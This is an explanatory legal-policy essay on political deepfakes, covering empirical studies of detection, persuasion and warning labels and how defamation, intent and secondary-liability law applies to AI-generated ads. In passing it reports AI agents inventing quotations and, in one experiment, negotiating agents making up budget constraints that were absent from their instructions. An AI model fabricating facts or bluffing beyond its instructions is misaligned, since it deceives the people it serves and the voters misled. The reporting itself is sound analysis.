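In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues showed 632 Americans a short video for or against an invented ballot measure on housing assistance. Some saw a real speaker and others an AI-generated version. The researchers did not mention deepfakes until afterwards, when they asked participants to judge what they had seen. Of those who had watched a deepfake, 16.4% identified it and 58.7% thought it was real. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who knew nothing about them.

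The first figure overstates how convincing the videos were. Across real and fake videos together, 56.5% of guesses were "real" and only 19.3% were "deepfake", so most people seem to have assumed the videos were authentic without finding evidence of it. That assumption still matters a great deal for the law, because voters scrolling through a feed do not inspect each clip, and a reasonable viewer probably does not either.

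Detection also depends heavily on what the fake shows. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports a 2020 survey of 5,724 Americans. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 89% correctly spotted a fake in which Trump resigned before the election, but only 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton made an unexciting point about a tax plan. The dull fake about two fire stations is therefore probably more dangerous than a sensational one. Fakes newer than those 2020 videos are harder to spot.

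### Whether deepfakes change opinions

The same survey showed participants a fake video, audio clip or text story about an invented scandal involving Elizabeth Warren. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The scandal lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did. This level of deception is serious in any format, but Barari and colleagues offer little support for the idea that video deceives or sways voters more than other formats.

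Amacher and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between real and AI-generated speakers in how far they moved opinions on the ballot measure. This evidence is weaker than their summary suggests because they measured only the size of each person's change, so a participant who moved away from the video's message counted as much as one who moved towards it. Both speakers also read the same arguments. The experiment shows that a synthetic spokesperson can be about as effective as a real one, but it did not test the effect of a fake in which a candidate says things they never said.

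Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested the effects of homemade deepfakes of two Irish politicians. In some cases the fakes cut reported willingness to vote for the target by up to 20%. However, PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the effect appeared for Simon Harris but not for Mary Lou McDonald. About 6% of people who read the false story as text later "remembered" the event, compared with 14% for homemade audio or video and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service. A deepfake can evidently harm one politician and not another, which is a problem for a statute that requires a jury to predict the harm.

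The harm may also be short-lived. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw either a genuine speech or a fake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters or a moderate Dutch politician attacked immigrants. Participants found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but their opinions of the politicians still fell, mostly among former supporters. Fact-checks made people more sceptical of the video without restoring the politician's standing, but the damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

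The evidence on fact-checks conflicts. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), an experiment on scandal videos, found that a journalist's correction reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. The results may differ because of the videos' content. A correction can directly answer a false accusation of corruption, but watching someone rant about foreigners may be unpleasant even for viewers who don't believe it happened.

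Outside the laboratory, effects look smaller still. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that found what its title states. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, but most were benign or non-political, and harmful ones drew only 0.1% of views on X. This suggests that most deepfakes do little harm because few people see them, but a campaign can buy airtime to show a fake to a larger audience.

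### Whether a label removes the influence

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, 275 participants watched a video of a fictional local official and rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Those who saw a deepfake in which he appeared to admit taking a bribe, with no warning, gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who were told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake gave an average of 0.62. A control group, which saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, gave an average of −0.29.

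By that measure, the warning removed about 60% of the video's influence. Warned viewers still differed from the control group by 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment the difference was 0.96, a large effect. Some viewers said they knew the video was fake but still gave it as their reason for thinking the man guilty.

Using a fictional official may have inflated the result. Participants knew nothing else about him, and some may have treated the video as evidence about a character in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. A voter who has watched a real mayor for eight years has other evidence to weigh against a video flagged as fake.

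The basic result has held up in larger samples. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of his guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. Even a warning combined with a voiceover calling the witness a convicted fraudster only halved the effect, compared with an unwarned video of a respected doctor. These warnings were stronger than most real labels, since they filled the screen for at least five seconds before the video began.

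Labels reduce persuasion even less when a message relies on argument instead of apparent evidence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-written did not significantly change this effect. This is less troubling than the deepfake result because an AI-written argument can still be sound, whereas a fabricated confession is worthless as evidence.

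Labels can also hurt honest campaigns. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a mock mayoral ad with and without an AI disclaimer. Viewers trusted the message less with the disclaimer, even if the ad contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Many did not notice the disclaimer when it was in small type. The sponsor represents people who make such ads and has an interest in lighter rules, but the finding about type size fits common sense and explains why Hawaii required letters at least as large as any other text in the video.

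A label reduces deception but does not eliminate it. This is a fair argument for disclosure rules as a partial remedy that imposes little burden, but not a good reason to treat a labelled fake of an opponent as harmless.

### Why no court could show that one ad changed a result

Experiments can measure a video's average effect because researchers randomly decide who sees it. An election has no randomly assigned control group, and a court cannot rerun the vote without the ad. The secret ballot also prevents the court from checking who switched votes. Voters could testify, but they may misremember their reasons or slant their answers to help their side.

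Suppose the candidate in the invented race loses by 300 votes and 3,000 voters saw the fire station ad. To change the result by persuasion alone, the ad must have made just over 150 of them, about one in twenty, switch from her to her opponent. That is possible but would be a remarkable effect for a single ad. Her lawyers could test this by showing the ad to a random half of a large sample and comparing the two halves' voting intentions. They would need about 1,600 people in each half to reliably detect an effect of five percentage points, and about 39,000 in each half to detect an effect of one point. That is more people than vote in many mayoral elections.

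Such a test would still measure what people say in a survey just after watching, not what they do weeks later after seeing the rebuttal. It would also miss part of the effect. Brennen, who researches AI labels, told Marketplace in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that ads barely affect which candidate people choose but can affect turnout and fundraising. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake for his defeat. The deepfake may have contributed, but neither he nor his opponent could prove whether it did.

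A survey experiment could, however, show that the fake made viewers believe something false and lowered their opinion of her, which would be good evidence of likely harm.

### The case for effect-based rules

The argument for effect-based liability begins with the victims. If an ad leads voters to believe falsely that a candidate will close two fire stations, the harm to her is the same whether her opponent lied, trusted a careless vendor or never watched the ad. The voters are harmed too, because they are choosing on false information.

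Critics reply that harm by itself does not show that anyone did wrong, since accurate attack ads also harm candidates and are meant to. This objection works against a rule that counts any loss of votes, but not against one that counts only losses caused by a false belief about what a real person did. Critics can also point out that the damage faded quickly in the Hameleers study. That finding helps a defendant whose clip ran once, well before the vote, much more than one whose fake ran three days before the vote or every evening for a month.

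A second argument is that the maker of an ad can usually prevent the harm more easily than anyone else. If the forty ads in the invented race lasted thirty seconds each, the manager could have watched them all in twenty minutes, and his staff knew the opponent's record well enough to question the quotation. Without legal pressure, he has little reason to check. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told some of 4,451 American partisans and independents that a party had used AI deceptively. People disapproved of such tactics, but the party's favourability did not fall significantly, even among its opponents.

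This argument weakens as the fake spreads beyond its maker. A volunteer who shares the clip cannot easily check it, and the detection experiments suggest that she would usually guess wrong. Checking 4,000 ads produced by an agent would also take more than thirty hours of viewing, though the campaign could run fewer. Most importantly, a maker can easily check whether the opponent said the words, but not whether the ad is likely to change votes. The effort of checking is therefore a much better argument for applying a test of appearance to campaigns and vendors than for applying a test of likely harm to everyone.

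The choice between negligence and strict liability also remains open. Under negligence, a campaign with a sensible review process would not be liable for the rare fake that slipped through. Under strict liability it would be, which might lead it to make fewer ads, but the candidate depicted would not have to investigate the campaign's procedures.

The third attraction of an appearance test is that it makes proof easier. A court needs the video, the candidate's testimony that she never said the words, and a judgement about what viewers would believe. Nobody has to search the manager's messages for evidence of intent, which may not exist if an AI agent wrote the script.

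An effect test is no longer simple once a statute asks about likely harm. In the Hawaii case, the state's expert described deepfakes as "sticky" and too fast for rebuttals to catch, while the plaintiffs' expert answered that written misinformation has the same properties. A jury would have to choose between such experts in every case. Even the appearance test may not be neutral, because jurors asked what a reasonable viewer would believe may well answer according to party. In the 2020 survey by Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed that a genuine, unflattering recording of Barack Obama was authentic. A rule that makes complaints easy to win also makes them useful to campaigns for attacking opponents.

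## Finding intent when no person wrote the message

A court applying an appearance test only has to look at the video, so it makes little difference that no person wrote the script. Under an intent-based rule, it can decide the outcome, because liability requires a mental state, such as knowing that the video is fake. The AI model has no mental state that the law recognises. The person who instructed it had one, but it did not extend to the particular falsehood. An ad could therefore deceive thousands of voters without anyone being liable. Andreas Matthias introduced this idea in 2004 as the "responsibility gap", according to Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026), an article on how the law should treat the apparent intentions of AI systems.

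The argument does not apply to rules that require no mental state, such as Louisiana's fines for undisclosed AI-voice calls. It is also weaker when a private citizen is defamed, because private citizens can usually win by proving negligence. Candidates are public figures and must prove actual malice, so any gap in liability is widest in politics.

Lacking a mind doesn't always protect a defendant either. Gervais and Nay point out that American courts have convicted corporations since 1909 by treating an employee's mental state as the company's or by combining what several employees knew. But both methods depend on people who knew something. Suppose one of the vendor's employees has seen its agent invent quotations, and another knows that nobody reviews the ads. A prosecutor could perhaps combine what they know, but a candidate suing for defamation could not, because she must prove actual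 malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, a requirement the Delaware Superior Court restated in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). If nobody at the vendor had noticed anything, neither the prosecutor nor the candidate would have any employee's knowledge to rely on.

### Four instructions, one clip

Whether the user's mental state extends to the falsehood depends on the instruction. Suppose four campaign workers each give an AI system a different instruction, and each time it produces the same realistic clip, in which the opponent appears to admit taking a bribe. She never took a bribe and never said she did. The clip runs without a label, and nobody watches it first.

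| Instruction | What the worker intended | What the worker knew or risked | Does an intent-based rule cover the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show her admitting to a bribe" | A fake confession | Knew that she had never made it | Yes, even if the rule requires knowledge |
| "Make the harshest ad you can" | As much damage as possible | Perhaps suspected that the tool would invent something | If the rule includes recklessness and the worker did suspect it |
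| "Summarise her record" | An accurate summary | Perhaps should have checked | Usually not |
| "Publish whatever performs best" | The most persuasive ad, whatever it said | Depends on what the worker had seen the agent do | Only with evidence of awareness or deliberate avoidance |

When the worker prompts the model with "Show her admitting to a bribe," the model generates the lectern, the lighting and the exact words, but the worker ordered the falsehood. He may believe that she took a bribe, but that would not help him under Minnesota's law, because he knows the recording is fake. In a defamation suit, his belief might excuse the accusation of bribery but not the invented confession. He has a better argument in Texas or Michigan if he meant the clip as a joke, because both states require an intent to deceive.

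A worker who tells an AI tool to "make the harshest ad you can" is not asking for lies, because a true ad about a politician can be very harsh. If she saw the tool make up a quotation last week and ran the new ad unread, she consciously disregarded a substantial risk. If she assumed it would stick to the files she had uploaded, she was at most negligent. Her prompts may help a jury decide between the two. A worker who replies "harsher" five times without supplying any new facts has reason to wonder whether the tool is making things up.

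**"Summarise her record."** Wilful blindness does not help the candidate here, because the worker never thought the clip was likely to contain a falsehood. He would be in a much worse position if he had watched it. A politician's confession to bribery would have been widely reported, and jurors can infer that he had serious doubts about such an improbable story. Because he did not watch the clip, he made an honest mistake, which an intent-based rule is supposed to excuse. The result would be the same if a human researcher had confused her with another politician of the same name.

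The manager in the hypothetical mayoral race gave an instruction that was roughly "publish whatever performs best." He did not care what the ads said, but not caring becomes recklessness only when a person notices the risk and goes ahead. The instruction also makes falsehoods more likely. If invented confessions do well with test viewers, they will make up a larger share of the ads the agent posts than of the drafts it writes.

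Recklessness is even harder to judge when the agent posts many ads. Suppose the manager knows that the agent invents a quotation in one out of every thousand ads it posts. If it posts 40, the chance that at least one contains an invention is about 4%. If it posts 4,000, the chance is about 98%. He is then practically certain that he will publish a falsehood, but has almost no reason to doubt any particular ad. A court would probably find no recklessness if it considered each ad separately, but might if it considered the decision to run 4,000 unread ads. The second approach seems to me to describe his choice better, but deepfake statutes and defamation law both tie liability to the particular item.

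Without AI, somebody at the campaign or vendor would have had to invent the confession. That person would have known it was false, and the campaign might have had to answer for an employee's lie. With AI, the same false confession can be produced without anyone lying. The gap is therefore real but smaller than the argument suggests. It consists of falsehoods that a dishonest person would once have had to write and that were published by people who suspected nothing.

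### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

Ayres and Balkin would fill the gap with two methods that the law already uses when intent cannot be known or there is no mind to have it. They would either ascribe an intention, as tort law does with substantially certain results, or ignore intention and measure conduct against an external standard, as negligence law does.

One proposal is that the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to meet a standard of reasonableness instead. Where the law already holds people to a stricter standard, such as strict liability or a trustee's duty of the highest care, the same standard would apply when they use AI. The principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by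 replacing a human agent with a program.

The presumption about the program does not make anyone liable by itself, since nobody can sue a program. Ayres and Balkin describe several ways it could lead to liability for people or companies. Those who use an AI agent may be liable for what it does on their behalf, as employers are for employees. They may also be negligent in training or supervising it, and a company that hosts a program for others may be liable if it fails to make the program reasonably safe.

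In defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model does not investigate a story before publishing it. They ask whether the model's makers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and updates. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design.

Ayres and Balkin would apply the ordinary rules of defamation to a person who writes a prompt and publishes the result, with two qualifications. Anyone who words a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or false, would count as having actual malice. Users should also take reasonable care in writing prompts and deciding what to publish. If the prompter is an AI agent, the product approach applies again.

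Under this proposal, the worker who asked for a bribery confession would plainly have actual malice. The worker who asked for the harshest ad might too, if she did not care whether it was true. That goes beyond current law, because indifference alone does not prove serious doubts about its truth. The worker who asked for a summary would have to show that he checked it with reasonable care. Read literally, this requirement makes a person liable for carelessly publishing a falsehood about a candidate, though the ordinary rule requires actual malice. For the agent that publishes whatever performs best, a court would examine how the vendor and campaign set it up and supervised it.

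This would be a large change for courts to make on their own, particularly in criminal cases, where a judge cannot simply replace "knowing" with "careless". Legislatures could make it. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 bill on AI in finance by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner, which would have imposed strict liability for securities violations unless the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

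### Does a standard for programs become a standard for speakers?

Since the program cannot pay damages, an objective standard for the program in practice applies to whoever used it. The campaign pays, even though the actual malice rule protects its political speech. As AI spreads through ordinary writing and editing software, negligence could become the usual test for political speech, and the volunteer who shares thirty clips a day would again have reason to stop.

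Ayres and Balkin's principle of equal treatment partly answers this problem. If a campaign would be liable for an employee who faked a confession, it should also be liable when it gives the job to software. They also consider the argument that audiences have a right to receive what AI produces, but see no reason why listeners' interests should require a subjective test for programs. Courts do not excuse a person who defames someone with actual malice just because the audience wanted to hear the story.

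The comparison with an employee works less well when the program resembles an outside contributor. New York Times v. Sullivan protected a newspaper that had printed an outside group's ad without checking it. A campaign that publishes a chatbot's draft could argue that it should be treated no worse than the newspaper. The best answer is probably that a person defamed by such an ad can sue the group that supplied it, which may have known it was false, but cannot sue a chatbot.

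The reply is strongest where nobody reviewed the ad. A volunteer who reads a chatbot's summary and honestly believes it has formed an opinion and deserves the same protection as someone misled by a newspaper. A vendor that lets an agent post unread ads has only chosen a process, and a court can ask whether that process was careful without punishing anyone's beliefs. A legislature could therefore require actual malice where a person had genuinely reviewed the ad and only negligence where nobody had. This would also give campaigns a reason to read their ads, since doing so would earn them more protection. However, it would be hard to stop campaigns from hiring someone to approve 4,000 ads without reading them.

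### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay go further than Ayres and Balkin by arguing that intent in law has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant to sell. They reason that if the law can find intent without looking inside a mind, it can sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional too.

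Under one proposal, a court deciding whether to find intent would consider how much the system did on its own initiative, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how sensitive the setting is. The agent in the hypothetical election race scores high on most of these factors. It chose the scripts, tested them and posted the ones that performed best without supervision, and the video was realistic enough for voters to trust.

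Gervais and Nay would attribute a system's conduct to the people behind it, without punishing machines or making them legal persons. Agency law usually makes those who delegate broad discretion bear the risk of how their agents use it, and an instruction to post whatever tests best gives very broad discretion. A careful campaign could therefore do worse under this approach than under Ayres and Balkin's. Reasonable supervision is a good answer to a negligence claim, but an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong however well it supervised him.

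It is hard to decide what the agent intended. In one experiment, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a small web server and made it face missing files, permission errors and other failures. Over fifty trials, that agent never changed its goal. This is decent evidence of something like purpose, but deepfake statutes usually require knowledge of falsity. The agent's steady pursuit of votes does not show that it treated the confession as false.

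Their other experiment comes closer. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, and they made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Bluffing about a budget is normal in haggling, so this is weak evidence about faked confessions. A coding agent also designed and ran both experiments with minimal human steering. Still, a vendor that has seen its agents bluff to get a better price can hardly claim to be surprised when one bluffs to win votes.

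This leads to their more practical argument, that a person can be reckless in deploying a system without foreseeing the particular harm. Evidence of how agents behave makes it harder for vendors to claim that they did not know the risk. But recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, and published research proves only that the defendant could have known about it. For the same reason, failing to stress-test an agent is not by itself wilful blindness. A vendor that skips testing to save money may be negligent, but one that cancels the tests because the first results looked bad is much closer to Pentalpha, which did not tell its lawyer that it had copied its fryer.

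Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one, and they want to keep criminal law as a backstop. They would also let courts draw inferences against defendants who cannot reconstruct what their systems did. That would give vendors a strong reason to keep logs, though a missing log is weak proof that anyone knew an ad was false.

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes a third approach, imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights and requiring companies to build agents that refuse illegal instructions. Such an agent would refuse to post the unlabelled confession in a state that bans it. The article argues most strongly for applying this approach to agents used by governments and leaves open how far to extend it. This approach would work better with effect-based rules, since an agent can more easily check whether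 a video has a label than decide whether its user intends to deceive.

### What courts have decided about AI defamation

Courts have started to face the question in suits against AI companies over chatbot errors. The best-known American ruling is Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group, according to the ABA Journal. Riehl worked out within ninety minutes that the claim was false.

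Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. A reasonable reader who, like Riehl, had seen the disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT made things up would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI acted with negligence or actual malice. He had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

In Walters v. OpenAI, the plaintiff argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, because no amount of care could meet that standard. She also found that he had no evidence of actual malice, since he could not show that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output he sued over would probably be false. General knowledge that a model makes mistakes was not enough.

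The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls it a terrible case that offers only limited lessons, partly because Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert. A better-prepared plaintiff could offer the kind of evidence Ayres and Balkin have in mind, such as a cheap filter that other companies use and the defendant did not. Voters watching a fake confession also differ from Riehl, because they have seen no disclaimer and have no reason to expect one.

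Starbuck v. Google, decided in July 2026, concerns what happens after a company receives a complaint. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's AI products made false claims about him, including that he was an accused rapist and that he took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that came after those letters.

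The Delaware court refused to dismiss the case. It distinguished Walters mainly because the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties gathered evidence, and Starbuck's suit had not reached that stage. It also noted his allegation that he had warned Google before the statements appeared. The judge had not seen his letters and did not know which false statements, if any, they identified, but for now she had to allow that they might have identified the ones in his suit. Starbuck will still have to prove that the individuals responsible for the output had actual malice, and the judge left open whether they include anyone in the legal department. If his theory succeeds, a complaint that identifies a false statement could establish that a company knew of that particular falsehood, and not just that its system made errors. A vendor that ignored a candidate's letter about fake bribery clips would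 then face a much greater risk of liability when the next one appeared.

This early ruling is weak evidence of what Google did. Judge Adams had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly succeed, under rules that the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes as unusually permissive. She let him rely on chatbot output stating that Google had deliberately engineered its AI to damage people like him. As Google in effect argued, a system that invents crimes is not a reliable source on its own design. For the motion, Google also assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so the court did not decide that point.

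In a 2026 case, a Munich court held that Google's AI-generated search summaries were Google's own statements and that Google was liable for false claims in them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Even if the ruling stands, deciding that a company made a statement does not establish that anyone there knew it was false, which an American public figure would still have to prove.

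### California's AB 316

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil suit who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

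AB 316 does not create a new wrong or reduce what a plaintiff must prove. Suppose the candidate shown admitting to a bribe sues the campaign in California. The manager may not defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but he may still say that he did not know the confession was fake, because she must prove actual malice. AB 316 does little to close the gap in a candidate's defamation suit. It matters more where negligence is enough, since a careless defendant cannot use the agent's independence as a complete defense.

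The text also preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant cannot use as a defence that the agent acted by itself, but may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The boundary is awkward because a defendant might rely on the same logs to support either claim. A vendor would have a fair argument that the confession was unforeseeable if its agent had run a thousand jobs without inventing a quotation, but not if its staff had seen invented quotations before.

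Defendants may also offer evidence that other people or companies were at fault, so the campaign can blame the vendor and the vendor can blame the tool provider. Since the law refers to a "plaintiff" and is in the Civil Code, it probably does not apply to criminal prosecutions. It is less clear whether it covers distributors. A television station that only broadcast the ad may not have "used" AI to cause the harm, but a platform whose recommendation system pushed the clip to voters might have, because the statute's definition of AI is broad enough to include such systems.

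## Dividing responsibility between developers, tool providers and campaigns

When a campaign blames its vendor and the vendor blames the tool provider, both may be partly right. In the invented mayoral race, the developer knew that the software sometimes makes up quotations, the vendor knew that forty ads were about to run without review, and the campaign knew that the opponent had never talked about closing fire stations. Stopping the fire station ad required all three pieces of information, and nobody had them all, so a law that covers only people who knew the ad was false may cover no one.

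Courts have two ways to divide responsibility, secondary liability and attribution. Secondary liability holds one party responsible for helping, inducing or controlling another's wrong, and plaintiffs mostly use it against the companies that supplied the tools. Attribution treats one person's act or knowledge as another's, and plaintiffs mostly use it against whoever ordered the ad.

### Inducing a user's wrong

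US courts rarely hold a supplier liable just because customers misuse its product. The main exception is inducement, which means actively encouraging the misuse. In MGM v. Grokster (2005), film studios sued two companies whose file-sharing software enabled mass illegal copying. The US Supreme Court held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses.

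The two companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to install filters, and relied on income that depended on heavy use. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable, nor would knowing that customers infringed or giving them technical support and product updates.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* narrowed the rule in March 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used for illegal copying. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, which it said ended 98% of the infringement identified. It permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.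 A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended that use. A plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected an established test under which a supplier was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

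Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that earlier cases had left room for other kinds of secondary liability. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection, without being liable, to a customer who said a more scrupulous company had cut him off for piracy. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its users' piracy.

### Aiding and abetting

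A person aids and abets a wrong by consciously taking part in it to help it succeed. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an ISIS terrorist attack, the plaintiffs argued that Twitter and other platforms knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their services, failed to remove its accounts, and recommended its posts to users. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the platforms. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices treated the automatic matching of posts to users as passive assistance and were "leery" of liability for a mere failure to act. They also found no duty for communication services to cut off customers they discovered using the service for illegal purposes.

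Two years later, the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit accusing seven American gun makers of helping dealers sell illegally to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces the main passages of Justice Kagan's opinion. Aiding and abetting usually requires help with a specific wrong. If a plaintiff alleges help with a whole category of wrongs, the help must be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

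Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that in 1943 lost an appeal against its conviction. It had sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month. Allowing for their strength, that was at least 300 times what an average doctor needed. It had also given him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and kept selling after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The gun makers had sold on equal terms to independent distributors, who then sold to the dealers. Mexico could not name the dealers who broke the law and gave no good reason to think the manufacturers could.

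None of these rulings binds a state court interpreting its own deepfake law, because they concerned copyright, terrorism and guns. State judges may well follow the reasoning on aiding and abetting, since it draws on general principles. They have less reason to adopt the limits in *Cox*, which rest partly on the justices' reluctance to expand the Copyright Act. In criminal cases, they must also apply their state's criminal code. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence, a standard at least as demanding as the one in the federal cases.

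### A general model, a voice-cloning service and an attack-ad tool

| Question | General model | Voice-cloning service | Tool sold for attack ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier encourage the fake? | Almost never | Only if its marketing or staff promoted imitating people without consent | Yes, if it advertised invented quotations |
| Does the product lack substantial lawful uses? | No | No | Usually not, since harsh ads are lawful |
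| Did the supplier knowingly help with this fake? | Very unlikely | Possibly, after a complaint that identified the customer | Possibly, if its staff worked on the ad |
| Could a safer design have prevented it? | Sometimes | Often | Often |

The developer of a general model resembles the ordinary merchant in the gun case. It knows that some people will make deceptive ads, but most will use the model for other things. If it sells access to a tool provider that sells to a campaign's vendor, it is even further from the wrong than the gun makers were from the rogue dealers. A developer that sent a sales team to help a campaign fake its opponent's voice would be in a very different position because of what the team did, not because of the model.

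A voice-cloning service also has many lawful customers, such as audiobook publishers, patients who are losing their speech, and candidates who want to address voters in another language. So it is not tailored to deception, and knowing that some customers deceive people does not make it an accomplice. But it usually has much more information than Cox did, because it can match a fake to an account, a voice sample and a typed script. The notices Cox received identified only a connection that a whole household or university might share, and Sotomayor thought this gap defeated the music companies' case.

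Suppose a candidate writes to the service, identifies the fake and the account that made it, and asks the company to stop. If employees read the letter, confirm the match and keep generating her voice for that customer, Sotomayor's reasoning might support liability, because it relied on the tort rule that treats substantially certain results as intended. Under Thomas's rule, knowledge would not be enough, and the service would be liable only if it had encouraged the fakes. If the account manager also helped the customer match the candidate's accent and offered a discount for a larger batch, the comparison with Direct Sales would be strong.

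The liability of the company behind the attack-ad tool depends almost entirely on how it sells the tool. Advertising that it can "make your opponent say anything" would be good evidence of inducement, but advertising "harsher ads in half the time" would not, because a harsh ad can be accurate. If the company also charged according to how well each ad performed and left out a filter that its competitors used, a court following Grokster could count both facts as supporting evidence, but neither would prove inducement by itself. The company could therefore profit from invented quotations without being liable for them, as long as it never encouraged them.

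The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for a wide range of online businesses. AI companies will cite the ruling, but the comparison is imperfect because Cox only carried files that other people had copied, while a cloning service produces the offending recording on its own computers.

A prosecutor could try to avoid secondary liability by arguing that the tool provider itself created the fake. Maryland's law covers anyone who creates a deepfake, and a court would have to decide whether the creator is the person who typed the instruction or the company whose system carried it out. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it ruled that an AI agent does not "access" a computer under the federal hacking law because only a person can. The technology site Techdirt notes that it is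 difficult to work out which person. Even if a Maryland court chose the tool provider, the prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge or reckless disregard, and a company whose staff never saw the clip would probably have neither.

### Section 230 and California's AB 2655

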